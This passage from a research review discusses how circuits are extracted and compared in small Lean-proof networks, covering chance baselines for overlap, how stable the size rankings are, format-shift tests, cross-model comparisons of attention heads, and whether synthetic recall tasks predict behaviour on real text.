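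All three results are 0.00585 because that is the smallest non-zero value the average can take. One shared head gives an overlap of 1/19, or 0.0526, and dividing by nine tasks gives 0.00585. Under each ranking, the two circuits therefore shared one head in one task and none in the other eight.

Random selection would give almost exactly this result. Two random lists of $K$ heads out of $N$ share $K^2/N$ heads on average. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses this formula to choose the length of its lists. With ten heads out of 1,024, the expected overlap is about 0.1 heads per task, or 0.9 over nine tasks. Sheng and Fu's simulated baseline for the attribution method was 0.00534, with a p-value of 0.60.

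The connection counts are still somewhat useful within a single network. Sheng and Fu checked whether the ten heads selected for each task were among the 100 whose ablation had the largest effect. In the dense network, 31 of the 90 selections were, and in the sparse one, 46 of the 90 were, compared with about nine expected by chance. However, the selected heads are concentrated in a few layers. If those layers matter more than others, any heads in them would do well on this test. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* also uses a baseline that accounts for layers, and the same control would help here.

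### Choosing a baseline for connections

For groups of connections, the average overlap on solved prompts was 0.163. Whether this is more than chance depends on how researchers define chance.

Sheng and Fu's uniform baseline gives each of the 37 groups that appeared in any top-ten list an equal chance of being drawn. Random lists drawn this way overlapped by 0.126 on average, and the p-value for the observed overlap was 0.040. By the usual 5% standard, the two networks share more groups than chance would explain.

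The score-weighted baseline selects each group with a probability that depends on its score in the given network. Its average overlap was 0.155, about a tenth of one shared group below the observed 0.163. The p-value against this baseline was 0.32, so the observed overlap is no longer unusual.

The baselines differ because some groups score highly in both networks. Suppose one group scores so highly that it nearly always appears in both lists. Two score-weighted draws will nearly always both include it, but two uniform draws of ten from the 37 groups will both include it only 7% of the time. Under the uniform baseline, this group therefore counts as evidence of similarity, even if every network with the same architecture would give it a high score.

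The score-weighted baseline is stricter, but it can also hide real similarity, because if two networks have both learned to rely on the same few groups, their scores will raise the baseline. The result seems to provide no evidence of shared groups beyond what the scores predict, but it doesn't show that the networks work differently.

Sheng and Fu calculated the same baseline for other levels of sparsity:

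| Networks compared | Observed overlap | Score-weighted baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense and 25% sparse | 0.287 | 0.215 | 0.072 |
| Dense and 50% sparse | 0.326 | 0.186 | 0.140 |
| Dense and 75% sparse | 0.163 | 0.155 | 0.008 |
| Dense and 90% sparse | 0.167 | 0.109 | 0.058 |

The last two rows have almost the same overlap, but only the 75%-sparse network is close to its baseline. Sheng and Fu chose this network for their main comparison before seeing its result. However, each row describes a single pair of networks, so the main comparison may not be typical of dense and sparse networks.

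Raw overlap can be even more misleading when compared across networks of different depths. Sheng and Fu compared dense and 75%-sparse networks after supervised training alone. On one set of prompts, the overlap was 0.137 with eight layers and 0.408 with four. The baselines, drawn this time from each network's own groups, were 0.139 and 0.395, so neither overlap was far from chance, and the difference between them doesn't show that shallow networks are much more alike. The shallower networks probably have fewer groups to choose from, because the layer is part of each group's definition.

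### Repeating the extraction on one network

Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on a dense and a 75%-sparse network and found an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80. This is weak evidence of repeatability in the sparse network, where the random baseline was 0.75 to 0.77. Baselines can be this high when there are few groups to choose from. With 12 groups, two random lists of ten must share at least eight, and their average overlap is 0.72. Only one of the 36 repeated extractions from the sparse network had an overlap significantly above its own baseline, compared with 14 of 36 for the dense network, which had a lower baseline of about 0.6.

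Jaccard overlap only measures which groups make the top ten, so it can't detect much when nearly every group does. Sheng and Fu also used rank-biased overlap, which compares the order of the groups and gives more weight to the top of the list. It was 0.86 to 0.88 for both networks, compared with about 0.4 for random orderings. The extraction ranks the groups consistently in both networks, so the Jaccard results don't mean that extraction from the sparse network is unreliable. *Rewired or Gated?* adds rank-biased overlap because Jaccard overlap depends on a single cut-off.

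The repeated extractions that gave an overlap of 0.79 used networks from another seed and a different implementation of the method. That figure may therefore not be the highest overlap to expect in the main comparison, and the fall to 0.163 doesn't show that sparsity reduced the overlap. Repeating the extraction on the two networks in the main comparison, with the same code, would give a fair ceiling.

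### Ranking circuits by size

Circuit size is easier to compare because researchers don't need to match one network's parts to another's. Sheng and Fu measured size as the share of available components that a circuit contains, and used it to rank the three starting points for reinforcement learning: curriculum, atomic-only and composition-only.

Sheng and Fu tested whether the ranking stayed the same when they changed the extraction. They ran the extraction a second time for the core circuit. For the other two objects, they switched between treating a head's query and key as one component and as two. The order of the three starting points stayed the same in every case, for both of the wider training distributions, and average sizes changed by at most 0.024. The least secure result was the order of the curriculum and composition-only networks in the pruning graphs with extensive formats. When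 Sheng and Fu resampled the networks, the two versions of the extraction ordered this pair differently 23% of the time.

However, the ranking by size differs between core circuits and pruning graphs. Curriculum networks had the smallest core circuits, but composition-only networks had the smallest pruning graphs at the main loss budget of 0.12. A claim that curriculum training leads to smaller circuits would therefore be true only of core circuits.

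The ranking of networks by pruning-graph size also depends on the loss budget. With a budget of 0.04, curriculum networks had the largest pruning graphs, followed by atomic-only and composition-only networks. At 0.08 and above, atomic-only networks had the largest. Sheng and Fu report full agreement at every budget, but they are comparing the two treatments of queries and keys at the same budget, not the rankings at different budgets.

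The ranking at 0.04 is also the hardest to interpret. Only 30% of the extractions found a circuit that met this budget, compared with 63% at 0.08 and 71% at 0.12. When an extraction found none, the program kept the circuit with the lowest loss, whatever its size. Most of the sizes at 0.04, and more than a quarter of those at 0.12, therefore don't measure the smallest circuit within the budget. Atomic-only networks solve very few compositional problems, so their extractions may have missed the budget more often than the others, but Sheng and Fu don't report the rates separately.

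In a further test on 12 supervised networks, Sheng and Fu ranked five levels of sparsity by the size of their pruning graphs. Treating queries and keys separately, instead of as one component, reversed the order of two levels with similar sizes. The average size went from 20.7% to 17.33% for the 25%-sparse networks and from 18.5% to 17.36% for the 90%-sparse ones. The other nine pairs of levels kept their order, as did all ten pairs in the support graphs.

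These rankings are probably more stable than the lists of heads or connections because each average covers many circuits. But they contain less information, since two circuits of the same size may share no components.

### What to report

Sheng and Fu recommend that circuit studies report seven things. The examples show the kind of mistake each one would help readers avoid.

| What to report | Mistake it helps to prevent |
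|---|---|
| The extracted object | Assuming that curriculum networks have the smallest circuits of every kind, when this holds for core circuits but not for pruning graphs |
| The extraction rule and pruning threshold | Treating the size ranking at a budget of 0.12 as if it also held at 0.04 |
| The scoring and tie-breaking rules | Reading a head overlap of 0.666 as a shared mechanism when the storage order created most of it |
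| The random baseline | Calling 0.163 better than chance without knowing that it depends on the baseline |
| The treatment of queries and keys | Attributing a difference in size to the networks when two studies counted components differently |
| The level of comparison | Taking a shared group of connections to mean that the individual connections are the same |
| Boundary tests and negative controls | Treating a circuit as specific to one task when circuits from the wrong tasks preserve most of the same answers |

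These reports would be easier to check if they also gave the number of components tied at the cut-off and the share of extractions that met the loss budget in each condition. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* recommends reporting both how common ties are and how the evaluator breaks them. The share of extractions that met the budget matters because a comparison of average sizes is hard to interpret if one group of networks missed it more often.

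## How far the findings reach: new formats, other models and natural language

The boundary tests that Sheng and Fu recommend measure how well a network performs on examples its training generator would never produce. They ran four such tests on their own Lean networks, which failed all of them.

### Lean proofs in an unfamiliar format

The four tests cover the dense and 75%-sparse networks trained on the narrowest range of formats. One adds heavier distractors, one relabels the format and one puts the goal first. The fourth keeps the format but requires deeper combinations of rules. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

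| Training | Familiar examples | Heavier distractors | Relabelled format | Goal first | Deeper proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum, supervised only | 63.24 | 0.37 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 0.00 |
| Curriculum, then reinforcement | 95.79 | 0.51 | 1.30 | 2.92 | 0.42 |
| Atomic-only, then reinforcement | 42.87 | 3.89 | 2.22 | 6.48 | 8.96 |
| Composition-only, then reinforcement | 45.46 | 1.62 | 6.67 | 0.42 | 1.88 |

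Reinforcement learning raised the curriculum networks' accuracy by 32.6 points on familiar examples, but by less than two points on each of the four tests with new examples. On three of those tests, these networks did worse than the two groups that had learned far less. All the scores on the new examples are below 9%, however, so the order of the groups may mean little.

These networks had trained on random names, random order and random distractors, so it may seem odd that a new layout defeats them. But random names only teach a network to ignore names. A network that relies on one particular name gets other training examples wrong, and training corrects it. Nothing corrects a network for relying on a feature that never changes. In the notation of the generator, if two networks $f$ and $g$ satisfy

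$$f(\mathrm{render}(s,n)) = g(\mathrm{render}(s,n)) \quad \text{whenever } P(s,n) > 0$$

then they have the same training loss, however much they differ on layouts outside $P$.

An attention head might find the goal by reading the last few tokens before the answer, or by finding the `⊢` sign and reading what follows. If the goal always comes last in training, both methods always work. When the goal moves to the front, the first method reads a hypothesis instead. Extra distractors could cause a similar failure by pushing the useful hypotheses into positions that the network rarely had to attend to in training. Relabelling may cause a more basic problem, because a token that never appears in training keeps roughly the random embedding it started with. Accuracy alone can't show which of these happened. The failure on deeper proofs is less surprising, because it involves new structures, which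 random names were never meant to help with.

The comparisons between networks still hold despite these results, because both arms used examples from the same distribution, but claims about proof skill in general do not. An AND circuit from these networks is a circuit for proving "p and q" in one layout, and nobody has shown that it does anything in another. Sheng and Fu likewise say that their results should not be read as evidence of broader compositional ability.

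These tests measured only accuracy, so it remains unknown how circuits change under a new format. The existing networks trained on the moderately expanded data could help answer this, because they have not seen the relabelled format. If they solve a fair share of relabelled problems, researchers could extract a circuit from each format and test it on the other. A circuit that works in both would be better evidence of a mechanism for the rule itself.

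### The same task in other model families

Language models differ in many more ways than the Lean networks do. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the attention heads responsible for indirect-object identification in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia and OLMo are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative blocks.

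Xu selected heads by where they attend. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Name-mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name, and S-inhibition heads attend from there to the repeated name. Xu then mean-ablated each group and measured how often the correct name was still the model's top prediction. The table gives the change in this rate in percentage points.

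| Heads ablated | Pythia (90.4% before) | OLMo (87.8% before) | OLMoE (58.6% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The largest drop comes from a different type of head in each model. Pythia's drop doesn't seem to reflect general damage, since ablating the same previous-token heads had no effect on a task of completing a range of years. For the other two models, Xu compared the drops with those from ablating ten random draws of heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, the random heads caused an average drop of 0.5 points, against 18 for the name movers. In OLMo, they caused an average drop of 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 9.3, so the S-inhibition result is less clear there.

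The models may be more alike than they appear in the table. OLMoE scored the correct name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% another token, such as a function word, scored higher than both. Its accuracy therefore depends partly on whether it produces a name at all. When Xu ablated OLMoE's S-inhibition heads, accuracy barely changed, but the gap between the two names' scores fell from 3.95 to 0.95. By that measure, these heads matter in OLMoE too. In Pythia, ablating the name movers alone raised accuracy slightly, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 53 points, and the wrong name then scored higher on average. Pythia seems to have a second route to the answer that resembles the one in GPT-2.

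Xu repeated the analysis on three more tasks and found that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had both the same leading type of head and the same effect size. This standard is easy to meet because effect sizes rarely match. For example, when the task was to remember which person lives in which city, previous-token heads had the largest effect in both OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points).

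One of Xu's figures also conflicts with earlier work. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on only 57% of prompts, close to chance, whereas He and colleagues found that it chose correctly at least 98.9% of the time. Xu picked names that are single tokens in the other three models, which may have put GPT-2 at a disadvantage. Until someone explains the discrepancy, Xu's other figures deserve some caution.

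Even if the figures hold, they don't show why the models differ. OLMo and OLMoE are the closest pair, but there is only one training run of each, so the difference could come from the experts or from the seed. Sheng and Fu cite a more encouraging result by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that algorithms and types of component can persist across training and scale even when the individual heads change, but they studied the Pythia family, whose models share a design and training data. With a generator, researchers could run an experiment that published models don't allow, training ordinary and mixture-of-experts networks on the same generated sentences with several seeds of each.

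### From synthetic recall to real text

Recall provides some of the best evidence that a synthetic task can predict behaviour on real text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models on the Pile, a large text collection. Some used attention, and others used gated convolutions, which need less computation on long texts because they mix tokens with fixed filters. The convolutional models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was up to 2.1 points worse.

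To find the source of the gap, they picked out tokens that a model could predict by recall. If a text has already mentioned "Tim Rice", for example, a model that reads "Tim" again can look up "Rice". They included the last token of any two-token phrase that had appeared earlier in the same text but at most 1,250 times in training, since a model could memorise more common phrases. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. In one comparison of small models, a convolutional architecture called Hyena had a perplexity of 5.00 on these tokens, against 2.16 for attention. On all other tokens, Hyena did slightly better than attention, at 12.28 against 12.45.

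They then tested whether better recall would close the gap. They added a small amount of attention to the convolutional models, in one version only where a phrase repeats. The best of these hybrids closed 97.4% of the gap. This is stronger evidence than the breakdown by token because the experiment changes the models' ability to recall and measures the effect on real text.

The same study shows how a synthetic task can mislead. Gated convolutions had already solved an earlier version of associative recall perfectly, which suggested that they could match attention on language. But that version used fewer than 50 tokens and had only one query per sequence, always in the same position. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues designed a harder version, multi-query associative recall, with a large vocabulary and several queries at varying positions. It reproduced the gap between gated convolutions and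 attention seen on language. The task became a good predictor only after researchers had seen the models fail on real text and redesigned it to match. This doesn't establish how well it predicts the ranking of architectures invented since then.

Researchers still rely on the task. *MDN* (2026), which introduces a new form of linear attention, calls it "highly predictive of language modeling performance", citing *Zoology*. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) offers similar support for other synthetic tasks. It reports gaps between architectures as large as 90% versus 5% on its generated tasks, and argues that the overall pattern matches what researchers see on natural data.

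### Recall becomes too easy

Plain associative recall no longer distinguishes between many newer architectures. In *Voltic* (2026), seven models scored above 99.8% on the standard multi-query version. They differed only when the values changed partway through a sequence, when a quarter of the displayed values were wrong, or both. One hybrid scored 99.9% on the standard task and between 65% and 87% on the harder versions.

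In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), all 24 models scored at least 99.4% on a popular test that involves finding one planted fact in a text, here about 500 tokens long. A harder recall task separated transformers from linear models, whose computation per token stays the same however long the text is. A near-perfect score on the easier test is therefore poor evidence that a linear model can retrieve what it needs from a long document.

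Adding more pairs can restore some of the differences. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compared several forms of linear attention with different numbers of pairs, and the simplest form was one of the two best, especially in the harder settings. Versions that gradually forget earlier tokens learned more slowly but were catching up by the end of training, so part of the difference was in learning speed and might have shrunk with longer training.

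A task that every model solves can't be used to rank architectures, but it can be ideal for comparing circuits. When two networks both solve the task, researchers can study how each produces the correct behaviour, and a difference in accuracy can't account for a difference in mechanism. The Clock and Pizza networks were informative for this reason. Researchers should therefore decide whether they want to predict performance or compare mechanisms before they choose a recall task.

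### Hybrid models

Many recent language models are hybrids that combine attention layers with more efficient ones, such as state space layers. The results of synthetic comparisons between these models can depend heavily on the task. In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove that every order of attention and state space layers has a task that it solves with fewer resources than any other order of the same depth.

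The simplest example is a list of about $m$ items, followed by a query for one of them and then a long blank stretch. The model has to output the item at the very end. Suppose the attention layer comes first and its window covers the previous $m$ tokens. It can retrieve the item as soon as the query arrives, so the state space layer only has to carry that item to the end, which takes about $\log m$ bits of memory. If the state space layer comes first, it processes the list before the query arrives. It then has to store the whole list, which takes on the order of $m$ bits, because the attention window at the end doesn't reach back that far.

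Trained networks matched this prediction on a related task. Cooper and colleagues tried all 16 four-layer sequences of attention and state space layers under the same memory limit. The 11 sequences with an attention layer somewhere before a state space layer scored 100% in every run. The best runs of the other five scored between 12.5% and 87.1%.

The ranking can also flip between two tasks that both test retrieval. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, state space models and hybrids of about 150 million parameters each. On a task that required finding a two-token phrase and copying the three tokens after it, the hybrids learned from the fewest examples and stayed accurate on sequences several times longer than those in training. The transformers did best when the task was to give a token's position in the sequence. A developer could not choose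 an architecture for language from either result alone, because language presumably needs both skills in some unknown proportion.

Findings about mechanism may carry over better than rankings. In Cooper and colleagues' eight-layer hybrids, the first attention layer made the answer to a recall problem much easier to read from the network's activity. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that attention plays a similar role in hybrid language models, where it performs the lookup. It also reports that the linear layers help build the query, which determines what the attention layers look for. A synthetic task that supplies the query as a single token leaves little to build, so it could easily miss this second role.

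Researchers could test directly whether synthetic recall still predicts performance by adding a synthetic recall task to a study like *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025). That study trains hybrids with between 3 and 24 linear layers for each attention layer, and scores them separately on language benchmarks and on a recall suite. If synthetic recall is a good predictor, it should rank these hybrids in the same order as the recall suite. Comparing its ranking with the one from the language benchmarks would show how much those benchmarks depend on recall.

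### Renaming symbols for pretrained models

Researchers have also run tests like Saparov and He's, which replaced real categories with invented ones, on mathematics and code. An early one, GSM-Symbolic (2024), turned school maths problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and found that models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, cites a similar result for computer code from Ma and colleagues (2025), and ran a renaming test in Lean. The test uses 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, a tutorial that builds up arithmetic from basic axioms. Li replaced names such as `add` with increasingly random strings, gave the models the renamed definitions, and used Lean to check their proofs. Accuracy fell significantly for two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.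 It didn't change significantly for three reasoning models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but all five models took longer to answer. Li concludes that the reasoning models are robust to renaming, which slightly overstates the evidence. The p-value for GPT-5 was 0.086, so a small drop is quite possible, and a model might recognise arithmetic from its structure without the names. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the result may not apply to newer ones, and it doesn't show how the models work internally.

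### Toy models as a test of methods

These results give some support to the objection that findings from toy models rarely transfer. The Lean networks fail when the goal moves to the front, the leading heads for one task vary between language models, and the first version of associative recall gave the wrong impression of convolutional models. An essay by Nanda and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheng and Fu, argues that fully reverse-engineering large models may be unrealistic and that researchers should aim for partial explanations they can test on practical tasks. By this standard, even a perfect account of how a small network writes one-line proofs would have little value on its own.

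Sheng and Fu reply that their benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, and that they make no claim about deployed models. They warn that using results from a small benchmark to guide work on large models could mislead people. This reply works well for some of their findings. Breaking ties by storage order, for example, could inflate the overlap between two language models' heads just as it did for the Lean networks.

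The findings are a less reliable guide to the size of an error. Ties may be much rarer in a language model or with a different scoring rule, so the Lean results don't predict how much the overlap would change in either case. The benchmark may also exaggerate some problems. Sheng and Fu point out that their nine tasks share a set of generation rules, which could make shared format cues easier to detect than in more varied tasks. Experiments on a small network with nine tasks also can't reveal problems that arise only when a model uses the same components for thousands of tasks.

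Researchers can settle much of this by repeating the checks on the model they care about. They don't need to know the rules behind the model's behaviour to break ties at random, extract the circuit a second time, or test a circuit taken from the wrong task. Other checks need a generator. The bridge fraction, for instance, requires a list of the atomic tasks that make up each compositional task, and no such list exists for most of what a language model does.
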